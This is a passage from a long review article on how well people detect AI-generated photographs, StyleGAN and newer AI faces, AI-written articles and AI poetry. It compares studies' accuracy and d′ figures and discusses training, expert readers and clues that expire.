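Pavão's argument also complicates the idea that unselected output represents what people see online. Someone who posts a single fake photograph of a politician will choose it carefully, but someone who posts hundreds of pictures a day probably won't. A feed contains both kinds, so its typical image is probably harder to spot than raw output and easier to spot than a hand-picked one. Kamali and colleagues argue that the need for human selection limits how many convincing fakes anyone can produce. That was reasonable in 2024, but software may have weakened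 the limit since then. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a fault in 99.4% of the flawed images, but also in about half of the real photographs. That makes it a poor judge of authenticity but still a useful filter for a forger, who can generate more images to replace any good ones it rejects.

### The real photographs

If people catch 76% of the AI images and wrongly call 26% of the photographs AI, as in the Kamali experiment, their accuracy is 75%. If the photographs were replaced with ones that people recognised as real only half the time, and nothing else changed, accuracy would fall to 63% and d′ would fall from 1.35 to about 0.71.

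Real photographs that people mistake for AI images are easy to find. In the Microsoft quiz that Roca and colleagues analysed, people classified only three of more than 1,000 images correctly less than 20% of the time, and all three were real photographs from the United States National Archives. The hardest, which only 12.6% of answers correctly identified as real, shows American troops in Afghanistan under unusual light, with a helicopter's rotor blades frozen by a fast shutter. The researchers think people have learned to associate AI with an over-refined studio look, and they found that the AI images that fooled people most were realistic but did not look professional.

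People do treat polish as a sign of AI. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) studied a Reddit forum where users discuss suspicious pictures. Its guide for sorting users' comments lists film grain and natural wear as typical evidence that an image is real, and "too perfect" as a complaint about AI. Such rules work well when the real photographs are snapshots. Kim and Kim took their real photographs from FFHQ, and a painting-like look and the texture were among the clues their participants reported most often. Phone users who mentioned texture scored about 4 points higher than similar people who did not. If the real images had been retouched studio portraits, the same clues would have made many of them look AI-generated.

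False alarm rates in these studies fit that explanation. People called about 14% of Kim and Kim's Flickr portraits AI, compared with 26% of Kamali's varied photographs from the internet and 41% of the stock-site pictures in Högemann and colleagues' experiment. The AI images and the judges also differed between studies, so the photographs can't explain the whole difference. But even within the Kamali experiment, where every photograph was tested alongside the same AI images, the share of people who recognised a photograph as real ranged from 28% to 92%.

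## Faces: one generator that became the standard test material

Much of what psychologists know about how people judge AI faces comes from a single program, StyleGAN2, which Nvidia researchers published in 2020. It is a GAN, an older kind of image generator, and the version psychologists use makes square portraits of people who do not exist. Psychologists have kept using it through several generations of newer software, so studies published in 2026 still describe how people respond to its faces.

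### Why psychologists chose StyleGAN2

Anyone could easily get the faces for free from a website called This Person Does Not Exist. Nvidia had trained the program on FFHQ, the public collection of Flickr portraits, so researchers could take real faces from the same source, with the same framing and image quality. GAN faces also suited experiments unrelated to detection. *How the fear of COVID-19 changed the way we look* (2021) used 18 of them as stand-ins for real people because the spacing of eyes and mouth was the same in every face. A serious limitation of StyleGAN2, as *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025) points out, is that researchers could not specify what the face or the picture should look like.

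Sophie Nightingale, a psychologist at Lancaster University, and Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, ran the experiment that made StyleGAN2 the standard. In 2022 they asked people to tell StyleGAN2 faces from real ones, and the two were nearly indistinguishable, according to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces*. They used 800 faces and also found that people rated the AI faces as more trustworthy, according to the World Economic Forum's *People trust AI fake faces more than real ones* (2022). They then published the pictures and the participants' answers, so other laboratories could reuse them.

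*AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) describes how the faces were chosen. Each AI face had a blurred or mostly plain background and no obvious faults, such as an extra face behind the main one. Each real face came from FFHQ and matched an AI face as closely as possible in sex, posture and expression. This mild curation makes the AI faces harder to spot than raw output. Miller and colleagues defend it by arguing that fraudsters also reject pictures with visible faults.

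### Faces that pass for human more often than people do

Miller and colleagues first reanalysed the answers from Nightingale and Farid's 315 participants, separating the faces by race. They then showed the 100 AI and 100 real White faces to 124 new judges, all White US residents aged 18 to 50. Each judge saw 50 AI and 50 real faces of one sex, one at a time, with no time limit.

| Faces | AI faces judged human | Real faces judged human |
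|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and Farid, non-White | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| Nightingale and Farid, White | 69.5% | 52.2% |
| Miller and colleagues, White | 65.9% | 51.1% |

People called AI pictures of White faces human more often than they did photographs of real White people, an effect Miller and colleagues call AI hyperrealism. The average d′ for White faces was −0.59 in the older data and −0.49 in the new experiment. For non-White faces, people were guessing. Accuracy on Nightingale and Farid's faces was therefore about 50% for non-White faces and 41% for White ones. White faces made up a quarter of the 800, so if people saw every group equally often, overall accuracy was about 48%, which looks like guessing even though people did worse than that on White faces.

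People who see no difference between the two kinds of face will be right about half the time, so a group that scores well below that must be noticing a difference and attaching the wrong label to it. If Miller and colleagues' judges had reversed every answer, their accuracy would have risen from about 43% to 57%.

They also had little idea that they were wrong. People who made more mistakes about AI faces tended to be more confident in their answers about them (a correlation of 0.39). Of the judges, 51% performed poorly and had confidence that did not indicate whether they were right.

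### Averageness and the training photographs

Miller and colleagues explain hyperrealism with face-space theory, which treats every face as a point in a many-dimensional space. Average faces are crowded together near the centre, and distinctive faces lie further out. A generator learns the most common patterns in its training photographs, so its faces should cluster near the centre, where they would look familiar and be hard to remember.

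To test this, the researchers asked 610 new people to rate the same 200 faces, without mentioning that any came from a computer. Each person rated one of 14 qualities, such as symmetry or skin smoothness. As the theory predicts, the raters found the AI faces more average, familiar and attractive than the real ones, and less memorable.

The researchers then compared these ratings with the earlier judges' answers. Judges tended to call well-proportioned faces human, but the AI faces had better proportions. They also wrongly took familiar and unmemorable faces to be human. They correctly took symmetry, attractiveness and consistent lighting as signs of AI, but these clues had less combined effect than the misleading ones (0.37 against 0.67 on a standardised scale). A statistical model using all 14 ratings could sort the faces into AI and real with 94% accuracy, so people's impressions contained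 enough information to identify the AI faces, but the judges misinterpreted it.

Averageness had almost no direct influence on the judges, so any effect must have come through related qualities such as proportion and familiarity. Ivory and Nightingale later found that averageness does not reliably predict how real a face looks, whether a GAN or a diffusion model made it.

The proposed explanation for the difference between White and non-White faces is that StyleGAN2's training photographs were about 69% White, so it learned White faces best. Screening can't account for the difference, because Nightingale and Farid applied the same criteria to both groups. But nobody has shown that changing the training photographs would change the result. Miller and colleagues propose testing this by comparing a GAN trained on equal numbers of faces of each race with GANs trained on each group separately.

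Evidence from a different generator suggests that the racial mix is at most part of the cause. Gauthier (2026), in *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, paired poor-quality webcam photographs with faces that ChatGPT-4o had made in a similar style. Most of the 169 participants in two studies took the AI faces for real, and the effect was not limited to White faces. It was stronger when the two faces in a pair matched in race and sex, although both studies used the same faces. Most participants could tell the two kinds of face apart very well, but many labelled them the wrong way round. A slightly more polished face apparently looks like the real one beside a bad webcam picture. Kim and Kim's participants did far better when they judged AI portraits, some from ChatGPT-4o, alongside Flickr photographs, so hyperrealism depends on the real photographs as well as the AI faces.

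### Newer studies, older faces

In February 2026, the University of New South Wales announced research on "super-recognisers", people with exceptional ability to recognise faces. In the announcement, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, Gilbert (2026) described AI faces as "now almost impossible to distinguish from real ones" and told readers that their confidence was out of date. The study itself, *Too good to be true* (Dunn, White and colleagues, 2026), found that 36 super-recognisers beat a typical sample by 15% and a group of 89 motivated volunteers by 7%. The AI faces came from StyleGAN2, according to *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025). The study is good evidence about super-recognisers, but faces made by a 2020 program don't support the word "now" in the announcement.

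Gray and colleagues tested faces from StyleGAN3, StyleGAN2's 2021 successor, and also found that super-recognisers did better than ordinary judges. Super-recognisers caught 41% of the AI faces (d′ of about 0), while ordinary judges recruited online caught 31% (d′ of −0.49). Because their participants did worse than those in earlier studies, Gray and colleagues concluded that newer GANs make more realistic faces. But Guo and colleagues tested both generators on the same people and found StyleGAN3 faces easier to spot than StyleGAN2 faces. Their comparison is better evidence because it was made within one experiment, whereas Gray and colleagues' result could equally come from their choice of pictures or participants.

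*Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces* (Chow, McGugin and Gauthier, 2025), a Vanderbilt University study, examined why some people are consistently better at this than others. The researchers built a test, whose AI-generated faces also came from StyleGAN, and gave it to samples of 250 people. The best predictor of success was a general ability to recognise objects of any kind. Intelligence, experience with AI and skill at recognising faces did not predict success, according to Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery* (2026).

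This seems to contradict the results for super-recognisers. One possible explanation is that their advantage comes from general visual skill, since Gray and colleagues note that they also do well on some tasks without faces. Gray and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which super-recognisers were no better than other people at spotting deepfake videos, and Dunn said in PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI generated faces* that some of the best judges of AI faces were not super-recognisers.

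*Framing digital inauthenticity* (Sarno, Solorio and colleagues, 2026) found that people were worse at spotting AI faces than scam emails and texts. The paper lists "GAN images" among its keywords. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a review of recent experiments, reports that its 166 participants identified AI faces at a rate below chance. If that refers to the hit rate, it may show only that people were reluctant to answer "AI".

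Two recent studies of newer generators got opposite results. In the ChatGPT study mentioned earlier for its criticism of StyleGAN2, people called 62% of the real faces real and 80% of the AI ones, an even higher share than for StyleGAN2's White faces. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, used 20 faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, and 20 real faces from Nightingale and Farid's collection. Their 172 judges, aged 18 to 30, called about 74% of the real faces real and 43% of the AI ones. (The paper gives 36.8% and 21.3%, which are shares of all the faces together.) The judges' d′ was 0.85, with no sign of hyperrealism, and they were more confident when they were right. The generator was not the only difference from Miller and colleagues' experiment, since the faces came from four racial groups and the judges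 saw labelled examples first.

The table compares untrained judges' accuracy across these studies. In one of them, the conference poster *Discriminating between Real and AI-Generated Faces* (Pagan-Maldonado, Muntunga and Duffy, 2026), 400 participants each judged 24 real and 24 StyleGAN faces.

| Study | Source of the AI faces | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and Farid, White faces | StyleGAN2 | 41% |
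| Miller and colleagues | StyleGAN2, the same faces | 43% |
| Guo and colleagues | StyleGAN2 | 57% |
| Gray and colleagues, ordinary judges | StyleGAN3, shown in pairs | 42% |
| Chow and colleagues | StyleGAN | 61% |
| Pagan-Maldonado and colleagues | StyleGAN | 65% |
| *AI-generated images of familiar faces* | ChatGPT | 41% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Adobe Firefly | 65% |

Scores for the StyleGAN family range from 41% to 65%, a spread as wide as the gap between the scores for ChatGPT and Firefly. Any single figure cited as the human score for StyleGAN faces therefore represents only one of these rows.

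### Teaching people six features

In June 2026, Scientific American reported that training had almost doubled people's ability to spot AI faces (Macdonald, 2026, *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science*). The article introduces the result by discussing how convincing current image generators are, but does not name the one used in the experiment. The faces came from StyleGAN (Australian National University, 2026, *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*).

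Most earlier training taught people to look for faults, with mixed results. Gray and colleagues gave people about five minutes of this training, pointing out oddities such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth and then giving feedback on ten practice faces. Among super-recognisers, d′ was 0.74 with training and about 0 without it. Among ordinary judges, it was −0.07 with training and −0.49 without it, so training removed the hyperrealism but left them at about chance. Gray and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Bray and colleagues in which three kinds of training produced no significant improvement.

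In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) instead taught people to attend to their overall impressions of a face's distinctiveness, memorability, proportion, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness, building on ratings collected by Miller and colleagues. All 45 participants improved on faces they had not seen in training. Average accuracy nearly doubled, and some participants became almost perfect. A control group that took the test twice without training ruled out practice as the cause, and a team in Canada replicated the result online.

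The gain is impressive, but accuracy can only nearly double if it starts at around 50% or lower. If the participants began at 43%, like Miller and colleagues' judges, they would have finished at around 80%. Part of such an improvement may come from learning to interpret the clues correctly, since untrained people already notice a difference but misread it. Judges of Ivory and colleagues' Firefly faces began at 65%, so no training could have doubled their score.

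### Whether the training carries over

None of these training experiments tested people on a generator outside the StyleGAN family. Gray and colleagues trained and tested with StyleGAN3. Seabrooke, Pattni and Highman (2024), in *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*, trained people in four experiments with 661 participants in total. All the AI faces came from StyleGAN2. The trained people they retested after 20 days were still better than chance. In July 2026 Dawel said the team still needed to find out whether its training works on other AI-generated faces.

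Dawel and colleagues argue that generative AI inherently tends toward the typical, so lessons about overall impressions should outlast lessons about odd earrings and extra fingers. Ivory and colleagues' data give some reason for doubt. Their judges rated the Firefly faces as slightly more distinctive than the real ones (3.18 against 3.05 on a five-point scale), the opposite of what Miller and colleagues found for StyleGAN2. Someone who had learned that AI faces are less distinctive would look for the wrong thing in Firefly faces. But the gap is small, and judges gave these ratings just after deciding whether each face was real, so their suspicions may have affected the ratings.

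The usefulness of other clues also seems to change. Smooth skin made Miller and colleagues' judges suspicious, but it was no significant help with StyleGAN2 faces. With Firefly faces, people who said they relied more on smooth skin were right more often, and it was the only one of eight qualities for which this was true. Reported reliance on symmetry, proportion, memorability or attractiveness, all among the six qualities that Dawel and colleagues taught, was not significantly linked to accuracy.

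The closest thing to a transfer test is Guo and colleagues' general lesson, after which scores on single Stable Diffusion 3.5 faces fell because people had grown suspicious of real photographs. The lesson covered that generator, so the result is not direct evidence about unfamiliar ones, but it shows that training can do harm where people were already doing well. A StyleGAN lesson carries a similar risk. If it taught people only to reverse their first impressions, accuracy would rise from 43% to 57% on Miller and colleagues' faces and fall from 65% to 35% on the Firefly faces. Dawel and colleagues taught much more than that, but the calculation shows why a test on a second generator matters. Miller and colleagues warned in 2023 that training might make people overconfident once the clues became outdated.

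### The case for keeping the old faces

Using a six-year-old generator has advantages. Because Nightingale and Farid shared their pictures, Miller and colleagues could show the same White faces to new people, and the result was almost the same, 65.9% against 69.5%. Reusing the pictures also let the researchers attach 14 ratings to each face and connect them to judgments other people had made. If each laboratory had generated its own faces, nobody could have told whether a difference between two results came from the people or the pictures.

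Nvidia also published StyleGAN2 and its training photographs, so researchers can count how many of the people in the photographs are White, which they cannot do with a commercial system whose training data is secret. StyleGAN2 faces are old but still relevant to fraud, because anyone who wants a plausible profile picture can use them. A fraudster who needs pictures of a particular person, or several pictures of the same invented person, will probably choose a newer generator.

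Findings about who is good at detecting AI faces may also survive a change of generator better than detection scores do. Object recognition ability predicted success with StyleGAN faces, and in Gauthier's ChatGPT-4o experiments it did so again, after allowing for age, sex and general intelligence. Most people could see that the ChatGPT-4o faces differed from the real ones, but people with high object recognition ability were better at working out which kind was real. That relationship can hold even if one generator's faces are harder to detect than the other's, whereas an estimate of how many people an AI face will fool carries over only if the two sets are equally difficult.

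## Articles: readers who have learned to recognise AI writing

A general skill at recognising objects helps people spot AI faces, and they have it before they ever see a fake. Spotting AI prose depends more on practice. Some people who edit AI drafts for a living now know the patterns of AI writing well enough to recognise it almost every time, but there were hardly any such people when researchers ran the first experiments. A study of text can therefore go out of date because readers get better at spotting AI writing, even if nobody releases a new generator.

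Early experiments found that people could barely tell AI writing from human writing. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark and colleagues showed people text from OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. Untrained readers could not tell GPT-3's writing from a person's, and training raised their accuracy only to about 55%, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). In *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues tested 4,600 participants on job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb host profiles. Across six experiments, accuracy was between 50% and 52%. Participants relied on plausible but misleading clues. For example, they took personal pronouns as a sign of a human author, according to *LLM or Human?* (2026).

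### Five good readers and 300 articles

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, ran five experiments with 60 articles each. Half of each set were nonfiction pieces from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *Smithsonian Magazine*. An AI model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles, at similar lengths. Judges read the articles one at a time, without titles. They decided whether a human or an AI had written each one, rated their confidence and explained their decision in a paragraph. Nobody told them which answers were right.

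Nine people judged the first set, in which the AI articles came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Four had never used AI or did not use it for writing. They caught 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, a d′ of about 0.1, yet their average confidence was 4 out of 5. The other five regularly used AI for writing and editing. They caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones, a d′ of about 3.3.

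Those five then judged the other four sets. One contained articles by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and another contained articles that GPT-4o had written and then reworded sentence by sentence. The last two came from o1-pro, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. For the final set, Russell and colleagues paid the five readers to list their clues, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would fool someone who followed it.

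| Source of the AI articles | Caught by majority vote | Caught by the average reader | Average reader's false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 93% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 94% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, reworded | 100% | 95% | 4% |
| o1-pro | 97% | 79% | 3% |
| o1-pro with the guidebook | 100% | 74% | 7% |

People usually quote the result that the majority vote of the five was wrong about only one of the 300 articles. That result doesn't show that the average reader did much worse on the o1-pro articles than on the earlier ones. Over all five sets, a single reader missed about 13% of the AI articles. If five such readers made their mistakes independently, a majority of them would miss the same article only about 2% of the time, but a teacher reading an essay alone has no other readers to outvote a mistake.

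Most of the decline came from one person. Annotator 3, a copyeditor who used ChatGPT daily, caught between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in the first three sets, but only 17% of those by o1-pro and none of those that o1-pro wrote with the guidebook. This reader took contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used them often. The reader's skill had not changed, but it depended on AI models not writing this way, as earlier ones had not.

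The five readers' explanations mentioned vocabulary most often (53%), especially words that AI models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Sentence structure came next (36%), including "it's not just this, it's this" and examples in groups of three. The readers also noticed faultless grammar, a lack of surprise, and quotations in which every expert sounds the same. Only one noticed the repeated names, although an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones. The inexperienced readers treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and wrongly expected human text to be more grammatical than AI text.

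### Which kind of experience helps

The paper's title attributes these readers' skill to frequent use of ChatGPT for writing, but Russell and colleagues also selected them for accuracy. One reader came from a pilot group. To find similar readers, the researchers recruited ten professional writers and editors who often used AI and had edited its output. Candidates had to answer four of five difficult questions correctly and then classify at least 90% of the first 60 articles correctly. Four of the ten qualified. The high score on the first set is therefore partly a result of the entry requirement, so scores on the later sets of new articles are better evidence of skill.

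The six who failed were not necessarily poor judges, since someone who answers 70% of such difficult questions correctly would still fail a five-question test almost half the time. But the experiment does not show how well the typical frequent user does. Other evidence suggests that the amount of use matters less than the kind. One of the four inexperienced readers used three AI models every day, though not for writing. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 254 Czech speakers in which how often people used AI did not predict their accuracy.

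Knowing the subject or the genre is also no substitute for learning to recognise AI writing. Fiedler and Döpke (2025) tested 63 university lecturers on academic texts in German. According to Ramos, the lecturers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. That is a d′ of about 0.5. Professional editors of AI drafts have an advantage over lecturers because they know which model wrote each draft and have to correct its faults line by line.

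Skilled readers also exist outside American journalism. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried to find the upper limit of human accuracy, and their 19 annotators averaged 87.6% on texts in nine languages. They also found that telling the models how human writing differed from theirs partly closed the gap in more than half of the cases.

### Ordinary readers in 2026

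Two studies published in 2026 reported much worse performance. In the larger one, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026, *TURING*) asked 214 people to judge 500 texts, half of them AI-generated, in ten genres. After the researchers discarded poor-quality answers, about 59% of the remaining 7,943 judgments were correct. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.46 for a reader without response bias, though these readers leaned slightly towards answering "human". Accuracy varied with the genre, the generator and most personal characteristics, but not with age.

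Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, used a website called JudgeGPT, where visitors rated short news texts on two sliders, one from "machine" to "human" and the other from "fake" to "legitimate". They report 2,318 judgments from 1,054 participants on text from six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and three smaller open models. The average rating for each model was close to the middle of the machine-to-human slider, and human-written texts did not score significantly higher. They conclude that people cannot reliably tell the difference.

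That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. About 98% of the texts were AI-generated, so if the judgments were split in the same proportion, only about 46 were of human writing. With so few, a test would miss a real difference of 0.3 standard deviations about half the time. The published counts also conflict, because 1,054 people who each rated at least five texts would have made more than 5,000 judgments. The study does show that its participants were far less skilled than Russell's five readers, whose ratings of human and AI texts would have differed widely even in a small sample.

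The 59% average in TURING doesn't rule out such readers. If 5% of a group were right 91% of the time, like the average reader in Russell's panel, and everyone else were right 57% of the time, the group would average 59%. We can't infer much about the best readers from an average over ordinary participants, or about ordinary people from a panel chosen for accuracy. Within JudgeGPT, people who reported more familiarity with fake news judged the source of a text more accurately (a correlation of 0.35).

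The texts also differed in length. Russell's articles averaged roughly 600 to 800 words, while Milička's Czech passages were about 100 words and JudgeGPT used fragments. A short passage may contain none of the names, repeated sentence patterns or tidy endings that mark a full article as AI-written.

TURING also compared people with two automated detectors, which were right 88% of the time. The choice of tools affects this figure as much as the choice of readers affects people's scores. Among the automatic detectors tested on Russell's 300 articles, the free tool RADAR caught the fewest AI articles (15%) and a version of the commercial detector Pangram caught the most (99%).

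### Practice without answers

Despite the apparent importance of experience, participants in TURING hardly improved during the experiment. Kalashnikova and colleagues call the learning effect of 0.1–0.2% negligible. JudgeGPT's participants improved over their first 15 to 20 texts and got worse after about 30, but half of them rated no more than 12, so the later results come from an unusually persistent minority.

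The missing factor was probably feedback, according to an experiment by Milička and colleagues. They gave each reader 17 pairs of passages, with one passage in each pair by a person and the other by GPT-4o. After every pair, they told a random half of the readers whether they had been right. Readers who got feedback scored 65.1%, and the others scored 55.4%. With feedback, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair, enough to raise a reader's chance of being right from 55% to about 74% by the end. Readers without feedback did not improve.

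Readers without feedback also tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one, and they did worse than chance when they felt most certain. Feedback weakened the tendency to equate readability with human writing, and readers who received it no longer did worse than chance when most certain. The gain was still modest. By the formula for pairs, 65% corresponds to about 61% on single texts, which is close to the TURING average and far below Russell's five readers. The result shows that people can learn from AI text when they find out who wrote it, though seventeen pairs cannot replace years of editing.

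### How clues expire

A clue can lose its value in two ways. Suppose a reader answers "AI" whenever an article contains a certain word, and the word appears in 60% of AI articles and 5% of human ones. The reader's d′ is 1.9. If a new model uses the word in only 30% of its articles, the hit rate halves and d′ falls to 1.1. If instead human writers start using the word in 15% of their articles, the false alarm rate triples and d′ falls to 1.3. If both happen, d′ falls to 0.5.

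Judging by word counts, the most famous clues seem to have been short-lived. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) gives the share of abstracts in journals published by MDPI that contain each word.

| Word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| crucial | 3.5% | 5.8% | 9.9% | 7.9% |
| enhance | 3.2% | 4.9% | 8.9% | 11.6% |
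| underscore | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.5% |

Writers seem to have contributed to the decline in "delve" and "crucial", though new models may explain some of it. In abstracts on the preprint server arXiv, the best-known AI words began to decline in April 2024, while "significant" kept rising. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) argues that the drop came too early for new models to be the cause. If so, authors were probably removing the words they had heard about, or asking the AI to avoid them. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) also found that style words have become much more likely to rise and then fall in use since AI models came into use, while the change was far smaller for words about a paper's topic. Publishing a list of clues can therefore make them stop working sooner.

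Some signs of AI writing reverse over time. Russell and colleagues' early-2025 summary of their readers' comments describes avoiding dashes as typical of AI, but by 2026 Pew Research Center was listing heavy use of em dashes as a sign of AI writing. Pew's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* reports that in a sample of web pages, which mixes human and AI text, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words at the start of 2023 to 11.2 at the start of 2026. A group of 27 typical AI words and phrases rose from 11.9 to 28.2 by mid-2025, then fell slightly to 26.0. A reader still using the older rule about dashes would now mistake a common sign of AI for a sign of a human author.

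Other clues have become specific to one company's models. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked leading AI models to guess which lab's model had written a text and to explain why. The texts came from 34 models released between September 2024 and October 2026. In these explanations, stock names for invented people are a sign of Google's Gemini, although in 2024 they were common in text from GPT-4o and Claude. Pew lists the Oxford comma, the one before "and" in a list, as a sign of AI, but OpenAI's models now tend to leave it out of news articles. Broader habits seem to last longer. Balanced contrasts are still a sign of opinion pieces by OpenAI's models, and suspiciously polished quotations are still a sign of news articles by Claude. The explanations cover only what separates one lab from another, so they would miss a habit that all the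 labs share.

People have begun to write more like the models. Linguists have found "delve", "meticulous" and "adept" spreading through human writing and speech, as Klebanov (2025) reported in *Linguists say ChatGPT is now influencing how humans write and speak*. The models also learned their phrasing from human text, so Wikipedia's editors advise looking for several signs together, according to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors*. Even Russell's five readers sometimes mistook human articles for AI writing, and 31% of their explanations in those cases mentioned vocabulary, usually because a journalist had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial".

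The share of a reader's accusations that are wrong depends on how much of the text is AI-generated. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing doesn't account for this when it says that heavy users of AI are right about 90% of the time, and infers that an expert who tags ten pages as AI has probably made one mistake. The average reader in Russell's panel caught 87% of AI articles and flagged 5.6% of human ones. If half of 1,000 articles are AI-generated, about 6% of that reader's accusations will be wrong. If only 100 are, the reader will accuse 87 correctly and about 50 wrongly, so more than a third of the accusations will be wrong.

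### Models released in 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated Russell's experiment with experienced readers and models from 2026. The nearest published test, *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), used posts that an AI model had altered. Readers recognised 43.0% of the altered posts and 67.3% of the human ones, and some gave no firm answer. If those undecided answers count as "not AI", the false alarm rate was about 22% and d′ about 0.6. Readers caught 48.9% of the posts altered by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, compared with 37.2% for Gemma 3, a small model from 2025. Telling the models not to sound like AI did not make the posts harder to detect, and among Claude's posts, those altered under that instruction tied for the easiest to detect.

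That result comes from readers of unknown experience judging short posts that started out as someone else's writing, so it is weak evidence of how Russell's five readers would do now. Stronger evidence that new models still leave traces comes from using AI to detect AI writing. On about 36,000 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged only 0.01% of the English human ones, according to Desai and colleagues, whose team includes Russell and an employee of Pangram. But software may use patterns that no person would notice.

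In the same experiments, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right lab for nearly every text by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. It also named the exact model for 64% of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from 2026 models. It recognised a lab's style at once, but a particular model's style only after that model's writing had been public for some time. Experienced human readers may follow a similar pattern. A practised editor would probably still recognise much unedited AI prose from a new model, but might also, like Annotator 3 with o1-pro, trust a sign that the model had just learned to imitate. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters did well at spotting AI-written survey answers. The paper attributes their success to respondents who made little effort to hide their use of AI, and recommends human judgment "if only for the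 moment".

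## Poems and fiction: how the model was instructed and which human work it faced

Better instructions can make the same model's writing harder to detect. The effect was small when Russell and colleagues gave o1-pro a guide to the clues readers use, but studies of poetry and fiction have found much larger effects. The results of these studies also depended heavily on which human writing the researchers compared with the AI text.

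### Ten famous poets and a one-line prompt

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, collected five poems by each of ten English-language poets, from Chaucer and Shakespeare to Sylvia Plath and Dorothea Lasky, who was born in 1978. They asked ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot, to "write a short poem in the style of" each poet, and kept the first five results. Each of 1,634 participants saw one poet's five poems mixed with the five imitations, and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one.

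Participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly but reliably below chance, for a d′ of about −0.17. They judged the AI poems to be human-written more often than the poems people had written. Few knew much about poetry. About 90% read it a few times a year at most, and two thirds were not at all familiar with the poet they were judging.

In a second experiment, 696 other people rated ten of the poems on seven-point scales. The five AI poems scored about one point higher for overall quality than the five human ones, and every AI poem scored higher than every human poem. Telling people that a poem was by an AI lowered its rating by about 0.8 points. If the two effects add, an AI poem labelled as AI would still score slightly higher than a human poem labelled as human. But the ten poems included only one for each poet, so nobody compared a poet's own work with an imitation of that poet. Because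 the researchers picked the poems at random, chance alone would put all five AI poems on top in only one of 252 draws. The size of the lead is less certain, since it depends on which five poets supplied the human poems.

Porter and Machery's explanation is that inexperienced readers enjoy the AI poems because they are easier to follow. These readers also expect AI poems to be bad, so they take their enjoyment as a sign that a human wrote the poem.

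In principle, people could have used rhyme to recognise the AI poems. Every line rhymed in 89% of them, compared with 40% of the human poems. Someone who answered "AI" whenever every line rhymed would have been right about 75% of the time, with a d′ of about 1.5. This resembles the case of StyleGAN2 faces, where people noticed differences but misinterpreted them. Adding a request for unrhymed verse to the prompt could have removed the clue.

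### What critics can object to

The title of Davis's reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024), is a judgment of the poems themselves. Porter and Machery can answer that they measured what ordinary readers notice and enjoy, and that a bad poem can please people who rarely read poetry. They state repeatedly in their paper, though not in its title, that the judges were not experts. They also found that experience with poetry did not help, but their sample included too few regular poetry readers for that to be strong evidence.

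The choice of human poems is harder to defend. Famous poets set a high literary standard, but their work can be difficult to understand without notes. The five poems that people least often called human were all by real poets. Porter and Machery themselves suggest that readers mistook complexity for machine incoherence. People might have done better if the human examples had been song lyrics or light verse, even with the same AI poems.

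Using famous poets may also have helped the model, because ChatGPT 3.5 had probably trained on their work. In a Smithsonian magazine article that makes this point, the psychologist Keith Holyoak calls the chatbot a "quasi-plagiarist". Imitating an unpublished living poet would be a different task.

ChatGPT 3.5 was already an old model when the paper appeared in 2024. But the researchers used the simplest possible prompt and did not pick the best poems, so their result shows what anyone could get with almost no effort. In an earlier experiment by Köbis and Mossink, people could recognise AI poems chosen at random, but not those that a person had selected. By the time of ChatGPT 3.5, selection was no longer necessary to fool inexperienced readers. A later model would not necessarily fool them more often.

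### Two experts and one pair of poems

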